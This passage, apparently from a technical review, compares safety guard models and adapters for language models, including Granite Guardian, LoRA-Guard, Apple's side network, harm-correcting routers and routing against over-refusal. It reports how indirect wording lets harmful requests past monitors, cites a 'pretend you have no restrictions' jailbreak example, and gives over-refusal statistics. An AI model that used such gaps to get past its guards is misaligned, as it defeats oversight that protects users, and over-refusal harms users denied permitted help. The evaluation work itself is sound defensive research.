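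They tested the adapter on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a benchmark of model answers with known hallucinations. They counted an answer as hallucinated if any of its sentences scored below 0.1.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.2 8B with adapter | 67.6 | 77.4 | 72.2 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | 61.6 | 76.3 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 33.2 | 90.6 | 45.6 |
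| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 18.8 | 84.4 | 30.8 |

The adapter missed 23% of the hallucinated answers, and about a third of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated. GPT-4 Turbo missed only 9%, but two-thirds of its flags were false. An application that shows a warning next to doubtful sentences could tolerate the adapter's error rates, but one that deletes every flagged answer would lose many that were not hallucinated.

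The figures for the competing models come from the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark, and those models are long out of date. A current large model with a good prompt might well do better than the adapter, but it would cost more to run.

### Questions that the documents cannot answer

A model can avoid some hallucinations by declining to answer when the search has found nothing useful. The answerability adapter reads the conversation and the retrieved passages before the model answers, and returns "answerable" or "unanswerable". Danilevsky and colleagues trained it on conversations about government documents, some written by people and some synthetic, and used another language model, Mixtral, to check the labels.

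The two versions had similar overall scores but made different mistakes. On single questions from a version of the SQuAD reading test, the activated adapter recognized more of the unanswerable questions than the LoRA adapter (81.1% against 68.0%) but fewer of the answerable ones (83.3% against 87.2%). On MT-RAG, a benchmark of longer conversations, both recognized about 89% of the unanswerable questions. The government documents used in training came from MT-RAG's collection, which may have raised both adapters' scores there.

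In another experiment, Danilevsky and colleagues compared plain Granite 3.2 8B with the LoRA version on part of MT-RAG, using a search to retrieve five passages for each question, as a working system would.

| Measure | Granite alone | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions recognized | 8% | 37% |
| Answerable questions accepted | 97% | 88% |
| Faithfulness to the passages, on answerable questions | 75 | 70 |
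| Combined score | 50 | 57 |

The combined score gives full credit for declining an unanswerable question, partial credit for a faithful answer to an answerable one, and no credit otherwise. Faithfulness dropped because the adapter wrongly declined some questions, not because its answers got worse.

Recognizing 37% of the questions it should decline is a big improvement on 8%, but far below the 89% from the standard test. Even with the adapter, the model would still try to answer most of these questions. The result is probably lower than on the standard test because a search engine returns passages on the right topic even when they lack the answer, and those are harder to judge than plainly irrelevant ones.

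The adapter catches 29 more of every 100 unanswerable questions but wrongly declines 9 more of every 100 answerable ones. If answering an unanswerable question is as bad as declining an answerable one, the adapter does more good than harm once more than about 24% of all questions are unanswerable. For a medical or legal service, that threshold would presumably be much lower, because an invented answer does more damage there than a refusal.

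### The Guardian Library

IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* contains four adapters. The main one, Guardian Core, covers much more than the old safety check. It takes a prompt or an answer and a criterion such as harm, jailbreaking or social bias, and outputs "yes" if it detects the risk and "no" otherwise. It can also check whether the model has called a software tool with invented or badly formed arguments.

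Developers usually call these adapters through Mellea, IBM's open-source programming library. Mellea's *Safety Guardrails* describes a function that returns a risk score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the suggested threshold for an alarm. In its examples, a prompt that asks the model to pretend it has no restrictions and explain how to hotwire a car scores 0.9997, and an answer recommending exercise and enough sleep scores 0.0000. These cases are clear-cut, so they don't show how accurate the function is on hard ones. A score is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict because an operator who gets too many false alarms can raise the threshold, although the function will then miss more risks.

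Mellea has ten ready-made criteria. They don't include sexual content, although IBM lists it among the risks that Guardian Core can judge, so a developer who wants to check for it has to describe it in words. Developers also have to describe personal information themselves, and an example with an email address and a phone number scores 0.98. Custom criteria need testing before anyone relies on them.

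The factuality detector compares an answer with one or more source documents and is meant for sources that contradict each other. It returns "yes" when the answer is wrong, which Mellea's documentation warns is easy to misread. A developer who reads "yes" as approval would publish wrong answers and withhold correct ones. Another adapter rewrites faulty answers and should run only after the detector has found a fault. The policy adapter compares a described situation with a written rule and returns "Yes" or "No", or "Ambiguous" if the description has too little detail to decide.

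IBM's card for the library gives no accuracy figures and refers readers to a separate readme for each adapter. The scores of IBM's stand-alone guard, which uses many of the same criteria, indicate roughly how hard Guardian Core's task is.

### The stand-alone Granite Guardian

Granite Guardian is a family of guard models that run separately and can judge the output of any language model. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* describes the April 2026 version, which IBM made by fine-tuning Granite 4.1 8B. The training data combines answers from Granite and Mixtral, which human annotators labelled for several kinds of risk, with synthetic examples of jailbreaks and hallucinations.

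The table compares it with two earlier versions. None of the three wrote out reasoning before giving a verdict. The last two columns give balanced accuracy, the average of the share of risky items and the share of harmless items that the model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Version | Safety (F1) | Support by documents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
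| Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Guardian 4.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The checks on tool calls have improved steadily, but safety detection has hardly changed. Accuracy also varies widely between test sets. Version 4.1 has a perfect F1 of 1.00 on a set of simple safety tests, 0.78 on the prompts of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 0.44 on one of three sets derived from XSTest. When it checks whether documents support a text, its balanced accuracy ranges from 0.60 on a set of news summaries to 0.89 on the easiest set.

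The model can also reason before it gives its verdict, but this made no clear difference (it scored 0.78 on safety with reasoning and 0.79 without). That is encouraging for adapters, whose speed depends on short verdicts. IBM Research also warns that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

The jailbreak adapter's F1 works out to 0.92 on its own evenly split test, but that does not show it is more accurate than Granite Guardian. The adapter had to detect one kind of attack among mostly plain prompts, while Guardian had to classify many kinds of harm in both prompts and answers. Only a test of both on the same examples would show which is more accurate.

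IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that in 2025 Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a third-party leaderboard for guard models. That ranking predates version 4.1, and a high rank shows only that competing guards did worse.

IBM trained and tested the stand-alone models only in English and warns that adversarial attacks may make them misbehave. It recommends the larger ones for uses such as monitoring and spot checks, where moderate cost and delay are acceptable. Where limits on cost and delay are stricter, it suggests a 38-million-parameter model that detects only hate, abuse and profanity. An adapter on a model that is already running would fit between these two options if it proves accurate enough.

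### How much training adds to a prompt

The requirement checker adapter raised Granite 4.1 3B's balanced accuracy from 51% to 84%. This is the main evidence for using an adapter instead of asking the base model to do the check. The stand-alone Guardian 4.1 8B reached 84.4% on a similar test, so a small adapter on a 3B model appears to have matched a fully fine-tuned model more than twice its size, though the two tests may differ in detail.

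Both figures come from IFEval, a benchmark whose constraints are mostly mechanical, such as ending with a particular word or putting the whole answer in quotation marks. IBM Research also tested the stand-alone guard on InfoBench, whose questions are more often about content, such as whether the places in a list are in the United States.

| Test | Granite 4.1 8B, prompted | Guardian 4.1 8B | Gain in points |
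|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, several constraints | 56.9% | 84.4% | 27.5 |
| InfoBench, labels from GPT-4 | 65.6% | 72.6% | 7.0 |
| InfoBench, labels from people | 60.2% | 70.6% | 10.4 |

Training still helped on InfoBench, but the gains were less than half as large, and the trained model's balanced accuracy stayed below 75%. Most safety rules are about content, so the smaller gain is probably a better estimate of how much a safety adapter adds to a prompt. The answerability adapter also clearly improved on plain Granite but still made many errors.

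## Does a guard that shares the model's weights miss the same things?

A guard that shares the model's weights largely misses the same things, at least when it works from the model's internal states. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested three such guards on harmful requests that were worded indirectly. They caught 66–71% of the requests the model refused, more than any separate guard did, but only 21–24% of those it answered. The best separate guard caught 55% of the answered requests. Most separate guards had the same weakness in a milder form, and one had it worse.

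### What a guard can share

Developers can update a separate guard model without changing the model it protects, but the guard can be just as large as that model. *GLiGuard*, which introduces a competing guard with 0.3 billion parameters, reports that the leading guards have 7 to 27 billion.

Sharing the model's weights saves most of the guard's memory, and reusing the internal states that the model has already computed also saves most of the processing. An ordinary LoRA adapter saves only memory, while IBM's activated adapters save both. A guard can also take the model's internal states as input without changing the model's computation.

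### LoRA-Guard

At Samsung's research institute in the UK, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, designed a guard for phones, which rarely have room for a second language model. The same weights serve two paths:

1. To write an answer, the chat model runs normally with the adapter off, and its usual output layer predicts the next token.
2. To check a text, the software switches on a rank-32 adapter in the query and key matrices and runs the text through the model again.
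3. A small new output layer, called a classification head, replaces the usual one. It returns one score for "unsafe" and one for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as violence or privacy violation.

Training changes only the adapter and the new head. With both switched off, the chat model is unchanged, so the guard can't make its answers worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, the guard adds roughly 10 million parameters, which take up about 20 MB at two bytes each. A separate 8B guard takes up 16 GB.

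Elesedy and colleagues trained the guard on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and answers that crowdworkers labelled for harm, and tested it on about 3,000 held-out pairs from the same collection.

| Guard for Llama 3.1 8B | Added parameters | Harmful pairs caught | Safe pairs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model, prompted to judge | 0 | 77% | 71% | 0.67 |
| New head only | 57,000 | 91% | 30% | 0.85 |
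| LoRA-Guard (adapter and head) | about 10 million | 88% | 15% | 0.88 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (separate) | 8 billion | 52% | 3% | 0.68 |

In the second row, a head that reads only the unchanged model's final states finds 91% of the harmful pairs, so the model already represents most of what the guard needs. The adapter helps mainly by halving the false alarms.

The comparison with Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard, favors LoRA-Guard because LoRA-Guard was trained on data from the same source as the test. On a set of prompts OpenAI released for testing moderation, LoRA-Guard caught 56% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 3 caught 79%. The paper reports false positive rates of 51% and 17% on these prompts, but the 51% is hard to reconcile with its own precision figures. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, both did badly, with F1 scores of 0.39 and 0.30.

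Elesedy and colleagues give no timings. The second path has to process the whole text again, but it doesn't generate anything, so it should take much less time than writing the answer did.

### Disentangled Safety Adapters

Apple's design, described in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), avoids the second run by attaching a small side network that runs next to the base model. Unlike a LoRA adapter, the side network adds nothing to the base model's weight matrices. Its most capable version is a shrunken copy of the base model, with 25 million parameters and internal states that are 16 times narrower. At every layer it combines its own state with the base model's, and at the end it gives a probability that the text is unsafe. Information flows only from the base model to the side network, so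 the base model's answer stays the same.

Krishna and colleagues compared this network with two separate guards and with logistic regression, the simplest way to use the internal states. Logistic regression, a form of linear probe, multiplies the numbers in one layer's state by learned weights and adds them up. The base model was Qwen2.5 7B. The scores are AUC, the probability that the guard rates a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.50.

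| Guard | Extra computation | Hate speech | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe answers | Unsupported summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, 25M | under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression on internal states | under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Side network, 25M | under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate, 7B | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The gain is largest for summaries, where the guard has to compare two texts. A separate 25M model can barely do this, but the side network can use the larger model's representations. Krishna and colleagues don't claim to beat the 7B guard, because they may not have found the best way to train that guard. They trained and tested each guard on the same data set, and didn't test attempts to evade the guards.

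The 0.77% of extra computation for 500 tokens is a count of arithmetic operations, not a measured delay. The delay could well exceed 1%, since a graphics processor handles many small layers less efficiently than a few large ones. Preparing the side network also took up to two days on eight A100 processors, which logistic regression doesn't need.

The same design can change answers as well as judge them. A second side network, trained to prefer safe replies, produces its own scores for the next token, and the software mixes them with the base model's:

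softmax(λ × base scores + (1 − λ) × adapter scores)

At λ = 1, the base model acts alone. Krishna and colleagues set λ to 1 for prompts that the guard classified as safe and lowered it for the rest. On Zephyr 7B, which has no specific safety training, this reduced the score on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful compliance, by 93% and kept 98% of the score on a conversation test. Ordinary LoRA safety training gave the same reduction but kept only 90% of the conversation score. Part of the 93% reduction may reflect poor writing rather than refusal, because StrongREJECT also gives low scores to useless answers and the small network writes badly by itself. If the guard misses a harmful prompt, λ stays at 1 and Zephyr answers without protection.

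HiddenGuard, which Mei, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the model's intermediate states to detect harmful tokens as the model writes them, and redacts only those. This suits an answer that is mostly harmless, but it helps less if a reader can guess the missing words from context. ShieldHead is simpler and puts a classification head on the chat model's last layer. Both depend on the base model's states, as Apple's design does.

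### Which requests the guards miss

A guard adds nothing by flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway. Karne, at Columbia University, therefore measured how often guards catch the requests that the model would answer. He took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all with the same aim. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, then responded to each version eight times. A request counted as answered if a judge model found harmful help in at least one of the eight.

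Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne set every guard to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The table gives the results for the indirect versions. The first four guards are separate models that read the prompt, and the last three use Gemma's internal states.

| Guard | Caught when Gemma refused | Caught when Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
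| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

A possible reason is that the model's refusals and the internal guards depend on much the same signal. Latent Guard compares the model's internal state on a prompt with its average states for harmful and harmless prompts. On that scale, the indirect requests that Gemma refused lay 3.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and those it answered lay only 1.2 above. The guard's threshold was 2.1, between the two groups. When indirect wording leads the model to represent a request as harmless, a guard that relies on that representation also classifies it as harmless.

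Sharing the model's states can't be the whole explanation, though, because separate guards also respond to wording. When Karne pushed Qwen3Guard's internal states towards those of a blunt request, without changing the text, the share of answered requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random push of the same size had no effect. A guard from the model's own family also did no worse. With Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the protected model, Qwen3Guard caught refused requests 1.4 times as often as answered ones, compared with 2.1 times for Gemma.

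The gap makes ordinary benchmark scores misleading. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the directly worded requests but only 35% of the 71 that Gemma answered, so about 25 of its roughly 500 catches were requests that Gemma would otherwise have answered. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.91 on the indirect requests, close to the scores in Apple's tests, but missed 79% of those that Gemma answered.

Karne's checks mostly rule out the explanation that the requests Gemma answered were milder and the guards were right to let them pass. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and two automatic graders both judged its answers to 297 of them harmful. Human annotators also judged nearly all the answers they read to be harmful. When Karne pooled the separate guards, the gap appeared in all eight categories of harm.

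A more serious limit is that all seven guards classified only the prompt. LoRA-Guard and Apple's side network can also classify the finished answer, which may be explicit even when the request was not. Karne tested neither. His results apply most directly to simple probes, which can use only what the base model already represents. LoRA-Guard's adapter changes the internal states on the guard's path, so it could in principle learn to recognize requests that the base model treats as harmless.

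### Training the blind spot away

Karne's last experiment supports that possibility, although he ran it on separate guards. He fine-tuned Qwen3Guard with a rank-16 LoRA adapter on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the rest. Before training, the guard caught 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. After training on all three wordings of each request, it caught 98%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, because it had learned to treat indirectness itself as a sign of harm.

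Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings reduced those false alarms to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the answered requests. However, false alarms on XSTest's harmless prompts with alarming words still rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Adding more harmless examples of that kind and penalizing changes to the guard's earlier verdicts on harmless text reduced this to 4.8%.

Training a guard on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones is the usual remedy for false alarms, but it can make the guard miss many more harmful requests. Karne added 1,350 such harmless prompts to a training set that had the harmful requests only in their original wording, and the guard then caught less than 4% of the answered requests. Many of the added prompts were indirect, so the guard learned to classify indirect wording as harmless.

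### Does a LoRA guard lose accuracy?

A LoRA adapter can change a model in fewer ways than full fine-tuning can, so it might make a weaker guard even with good data. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues at Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring and guard software, tested this in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026). They trained two small models of 400 million parameters on about 29,000 labelled prompts, with up to 15 training runs per setting. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once and classifies it, and the other was a decoder, which generates text as chat models do.

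With standard learning rates (the size of each training step), full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate. The gap closed when Alderete and colleagues tuned the rate the same way for both methods. They did this only for the encoder, so the result is less certain for decoders, which include most chat models.

Training the LoRA decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict added 4 points and closed the gap. Training it to write a meaningless sentence of the same length did not help. Because the reason comes after the verdict, an operator can stop the model once it gives its verdict and keep the accuracy without the delay.

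LoRA may even be better than full fine-tuning for updating a guard. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) compared the two methods on ten new kinds of attack. Both reached a median defence rate of 100%, but on familiar prompts the LoRA guard kept a median F1 of 85%, compared with 80% for the fully fine-tuned guard.

Training data and model size seem to matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. All of Alderete and colleagues' trained guards beat a prompted 8B model on prompts like those in training, but they trailed it by 8 to 23 points on artificial jailbreaks. They also flagged 27–66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while the 8B model flagged 2–3%. Some of these false alarms may come from a flaw in the public training file, which repeats 3,363 unsafe prompts. Still, a guard built on a large chat model starts with more general knowledge than a small separate one, which is a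 reason to share weights.

### Combining two guards

The other argument for sharing is that it takes little extra computation. An operator without the resources to run a 7B guard has to choose between a shared guard, a tiny separate one and none, and in Apple's tests the shared guard was clearly better than the tiny one. A guard that adds only 1% to the computation can also check every prompt and answer, and leaves enough capacity to run a second guard.

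How much the second guard adds depends on whether it misses the same requests. If the guards miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the harmful requests, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose each guard misses 30%, and the software blocks a request if either guard flags it.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Caught by at least one |
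|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 9% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 (identical) | 30% | 70% |

Misses become correlated when some requests are hard for every guard. On Karne's directly worded requests, Llama Guard 3 missed 23% and the linear probe missed 21%. If those misses were independent, 5% of the requests would get past both. But each guard missed 65% of the requests that Gemma answered. Even if their misses were independent within that group, 42% of its requests would get past both, about eight times the 5% calculated from the overall rates.

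Using two guards also adds up their false alarms. gpt-oss-safeguard alone flagged 1% of ordinary prompts and let through 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly. Adding WildGuard cut that to 108, but the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. When gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold was loosened to flag 1.8% on its own, it let through 116, so the second guard stopped only eight more. Karne also held the pairs to 1% false alarms in total. Under that limit, no pair that blocked a request whenever either guard flagged it beat the best single guard. Averaging the two guards' scores worked better for gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard, which then let through 133.

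Karne attributes this to a common blind spot, but on these 344 requests the two probes' misses overlapped only modestly more than chance would predict. 276 requests got past both probes, against 261 expected if their misses were unrelated. 190 got past both gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard, against an expected 192. This suggests that a guard inside the model is better paired with a separate guard than with another internal one, although gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts varied between runs, which would hide some overlap. The strict limit on false alarms explains much of the poor result, because each guard in a pair has to flag less than it would alone.

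Using the second guard only to recheck flagged prompts eases that limit, but it doesn't catch any requests the first guard missed. To catch those, the second guard has to check the prompts the first one passed. These make up most of the traffic, so checking them uses much of the compute saved by having a lightweight first guard.

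## Can adapters rewrite harmful answers instead of blocking them?

Adapters can rewrite harmful answers, but in the most complete test so far, the same model did about as well when prompted to rewrite them. The router, which decides whether an answer needs rewriting and which kind of harm to remove, is the more useful trained part.

The argument for rewriting harmful answers is that blocking them leaves the user with nothing. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people different replies to requests that could be innocent or malicious. Replies that gave general information without usable details caused less than half the negative reactions that flat refusals did. But participants liked full answers best, even when the scenario gave them a malicious motive, so user satisfaction doesn't show whether a reply is safe.

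A developer can also train the main model to reply this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI did so for GPT-5, by rewarding helpfulness and penalizing unsafe content according to its severity. Adapters are for operators who run an open model and don't want to retrain it.

### From aligner models to adapters

The idea of rewriting harmful answers comes from *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained a separate model to read a question and another model's answer, then copy the answer or correct it. *Aligners* (Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) trained several such models, for ethics, factual accuracy and helpfulness, each with a small classifier that decides when to use it. Both designs need only text, so they work with closed models. But each aligner needs its own memory and has to process the conversation from scratch.

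Campbell and colleagues replaced these separate models with activated LoRA adapters on the base model:

1. The base model writes a complete answer.
2. The software appends the router's invocation sequence. The router scores the answer for general harm, profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and no harm, and the highest score wins.
3. If "no harm" wins, the user gets the original answer.
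4. Otherwise the software replaces the router's invocation sequence with that of the matching corrector, which writes a new answer.

Both adapters reuse the base model's KV cache. The new answer then becomes part of the conversation, and the base model processes it with its own weights.

### Training data and arrangements

Each training example needs a prompt, a harmful answer, a correction and a harm label. Campbell and colleagues built about 86,000 examples from three public data sets. BeaverTails has several answers per prompt, and they paired every unsafe answer with every safe one. SafeRLHF has two answers per prompt, so they kept the prompts with one safe and one unsafe answer. HarmfulQA has a harmful and a harmless conversation for each question, and they took the model's first reply from each conversation.

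The "correction" is therefore a different reply to the same prompt, not an edit of the harmful one. In one HarmfulQA example, the user only asks for help with a psychology question. The harmful reply starts to explain how to manipulate someone, while the correction offers help and asks what the user wants to know. Such pairs teach an adapter to write a safe reply, but not necessarily to keep the useful parts of the original.

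Campbell and colleagues compared three training arrangements:

- **Trained router:** they trained the six correctors, froze them, and then trained the router.
- **Joint training:** they trained the correctors first, then continued to train them together with the router. This would suit an operator who adds a corrector from elsewhere and wants to adjust it to new data.
- **Cold start:** they trained the router and correctors together from the beginning.

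Routing accuracy was similar in all three arrangements. The training objective adds the router's error to the correctors' error, but the router's error depends only on the router's own weights, so training the correctors at the same time makes little difference to routing. The arrangement mattered more for the rewritten answers, at least on the smaller model. On SafeRLHF, averaged over the six harms, a judge model preferred the rewritten answer to the original in 91% of cases with the trained router, 78% with joint training and 85% with a cold start.

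### How well does the router classify?

The router adapter's F1 score, averaged over the categories and weighted by their size, was above 80% on all three data sets, even with Granite 3.3 2B as the base model. Of the models that Campbell and colleagues prompted to do the same job, only Gemma 12B, which is six times larger than Granite, did about as well, and only on SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA.

However, the comparison favors the router, because the harm labels came from Granite Guardian 3.1 8B and only the router was trained on them. Guardian makes errors in IBM's own tests, so some of its labels are presumably wrong. The router's score measures how well it reproduces Guardian's labels, including the wrong ones.

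The test also provides little evidence about false alarms. Campbell and colleagues used only answers labelled unsafe in each data set, so the only harmless ones seem to be those where Guardian disagreed with the original label. In ordinary use nearly all answers are harmless, and a router that often flagged them would replace good answers with worse ones.

### Are the rewritten answers better?

Campbell and colleagues had two judge models, Llama 70B and Mixtral 24B, compare each original answer with its rewrite. The win rate is the share of cases in which the judge preferred the rewrite. The table gives win rates for Granite 3.3 2B, averaged over the six harms, with the Llama judge's figure first.

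| Method | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite without adapters, prompted | 95.3% / 90.2% | 98.7% / 94.0% | 99.3% / 95.8% |
| Correctors without the router | 96.3% / 90.5% | 98.7% / 93.8% | 98.7% / 96.2% |
| Full system (trained router) | 85.2% / 85.7% | 91.3% / 90.7% | 96.7% / 97.7% |

The correctors beat plain Granite by at most about one point. Results for the 8B model were similar. Both are chat models that IBM had already trained to give safe replies, so they may have had little left to learn from this data.

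The full system did worse than plain Granite in five of the six comparisons, probably because of routing errors. If the router wrongly chooses "no harm", the harmful answer goes out unchanged, and if it picks the wrong harm, the corrector removes the wrong thing. The drop was largest for sexual content in BeaverTails, where the win rate, as judged by Llama, was 88% for plain Granite and 56% for the full system.

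A high win rate is also easy to get because the original answer is usually harmful. A corrector that always wrote a polite refusal would probably win most comparisons. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not capture whether the new answer is relevant to the prompt. That is a serious gap, since the reason to rewrite instead of refusing is to give a relevant answer.

Judge models can also respond to wording instead of content. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models on pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology at the start of one. Llama 3 70B preferred the apologetic version by a net 66 percentage points. When the two answers came from different models, an added apology shifted the win rates it assigned by 6 points, and the order of the answers shifted them by 18. Those shifts are far larger than the differences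 between plain Granite and the trained correctors.

### Win rates and protection can disagree

An earlier IBM comparison, *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), shows that win rates can be misleading. It used three separate aligner models to correct answers from Granite 3.3 8B before any chat training. It measured the remaining harm with StrongREJECT, where 0 is safe and 1 is most harmful. One of the attacks tells the model not to use the usual refusal phrases.

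| Corrector | Win rate on BeaverTails | Harm, no attack | Harm, refusal phrases forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.446 | 0.575 |
| IBM's Granite aligner, 2B | 99.4% | 0.212 | 0.496 |
| Ji and colleagues' aligner, 7B | 94.3% | 0.079 | 0.086 |
| Ngweta and colleagues' aligner, 7B | 62.4% | 0.057 | 0.111 |

The aligner with the best win rate left the most harm. It rewrites only the answers it flags as harmful, and on BeaverTails it flagged 67% of the harmful ones. Its 99% win rate must exclude the answers it left unchanged, because a judge would have no reason to prefer an identical copy. The other two aligners may look somewhat safer than they are, since StrongREJECT also gives low scores to useless answers. Even so, a corrector that acts only on flagged answers can't protect against harm its detector misses, and the same limit applies to Campbell and colleagues' router.

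Without an attack, the ordinary chat version of Granite 3.3 8B scored 0.025 with no corrector. Rewriting is therefore a poor substitute for safety training in the main model, though it could still fix some of the harmful answers that training doesn't prevent.

The three judge models in Azmat and colleagues' test also agreed poorly. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.28. Alpha tends to be low when nearly all verdicts go the same way, so the judges may have been more consistent than this suggests. Three reward models, which score each answer separately, reached an alpha of 0.43 and gave lower win rates on most test sets.

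### One harm at a time

The router picks a single harm, but an answer can be both violent and profane. The violence corrector might also remove the profanity, but its training doesn't require it to. To handle this, Ngweta and colleagues apply aligners in turn and rerun the classifiers after each one. In a simulation with two aligners, this worked when they were independent or helped each other. When each undid the other's changes, five rounds were not enough to pass both classifiers.

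Campbell and colleagues leave correcting an answer more than once to future work. Their design could support it, but each further correction would take more computation than the first, because the base model would have to process each new version of the answer before the next corrector could start.

The corrected answer may also still be harmful. IBM warns that its *Granite Guardian 3.2 5b Harm Correction LoRA*, an earlier adapter for the same six harms, does not guarantee a safe result, and suggests running the guard again on the corrected text. In Campbell and colleagues' system, a second call to the router could do this with little extra compute, because the base model has to process the new answer before the next turn anyway.

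### Speed

Campbell and colleagues timed five-turn conversations on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory, calling the router and a corrector at every turn. As the conversation grew, the time to first token stayed constant with activated adapters but rose with ordinary LoRA. Campbell and colleagues expect a speedup of 7 to 20 times, but they base this on earlier tests of activated LoRA.

Users can face a long wait even when the time to first token is constant. The router can check an answer only once it is complete, so an operator who wants to keep harmful text off the screen has to hold back every answer until then, including harmless ones. If the answer needs rewriting, the user also waits for the corrector, which generates text at about the same speed as the base model. A 1,000-token answer with a correction of equal length would take roughly twice as long as the answer alone.

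*Stream Aligner* (2025) shortens the wait by correcting one sentence at a time. A separate model copies or rewrites each sentence, and the main model continues from the corrected text. This could also stop a harmful answer before later sentences build on it. With activated adapters, though, the base model would have to process every rewritten sentence again.

### What the trained adapters add

The trained router quickly decides which answers to rewrite, using only one step on a cache that already exists. It was more accurate than the same 2B model when prompted, although the prompted model also did well. The six correctors added little measurable benefit in these tests. The base model can use the same cache when prompted to rewrite its answer, as long as the instruction comes after the conversation, so an operator could train only the router and leave the rewriting to the base model.

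Trained correctors might be worth the effort where an operator defines harm differently from what the base model has learned, for example because of local law or custom. They might also help with errors that the model can't detect by itself, such as the factual mistakes that IBM's factuality-correction adapter fixes in long answers. Campbell and colleagues tested only common kinds of harm, which chat models can already avoid. A fairer test of the correctors would use rules new to the model and have people judge whether the rewritten answer still helps the user.

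## Does routing between safety and helpfulness adapters reduce over-refusal?

Routing may reduce over-refusal, but the experiments so far point more to the training data than to the router as the cause. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *MidPO*, routed between a safety adapter and a helpfulness adapter and improved both safety and helpfulness, but their main tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, measured this and found very few refusals, but they compared their model only with one that had never learned to refuse.

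### Why one adapter over-refuses

*Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of prompts to study false refusals. "How can I kill a process?" is a routine computing question, while "How can I kill someone?" is a request for help with murder. The prompts differ only in their last words, so the model's internal states for them are likely to be similar. A LoRA adapter applies the same matrices to every prompt, so it changes similar states in similar ways. If the adapter has learned only to refuse, strengthening its effect on the second prompt will usually make the model refuse the first more often.

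In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) show that a safety adapter can greatly increase over-refusal. They trained a rank-32 adapter for Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 harmful prompts about politics, each paired with a refusal. On three general sets of harmful requests, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but false refusals on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

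A single adapter can avoid this problem by learning to separate the two prompts, if its training data include both kinds and the model's states for them differ enough. A router does this more explicitly, by turning the safety correction up for one prompt and down for the other. Apple's side network also varies its strength from prompt to prompt, and Campbell and colleagues' router picks a corrector by type of harm once the answer is complete. MidPO's router acts on every token as the model processes the prompt and generates the answer.

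### How MidPO works

Qi, Lyu and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with little safety training. They trained two LoRA adapters for it, which they call experts, using PKU-SafeRLHF. This dataset has about 74,000 prompts with two answers each, and labels for which answer is safer and which is more helpful. They trained the safety expert on the safety labels, using only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and the helpfulness expert on the helpfulness labels.

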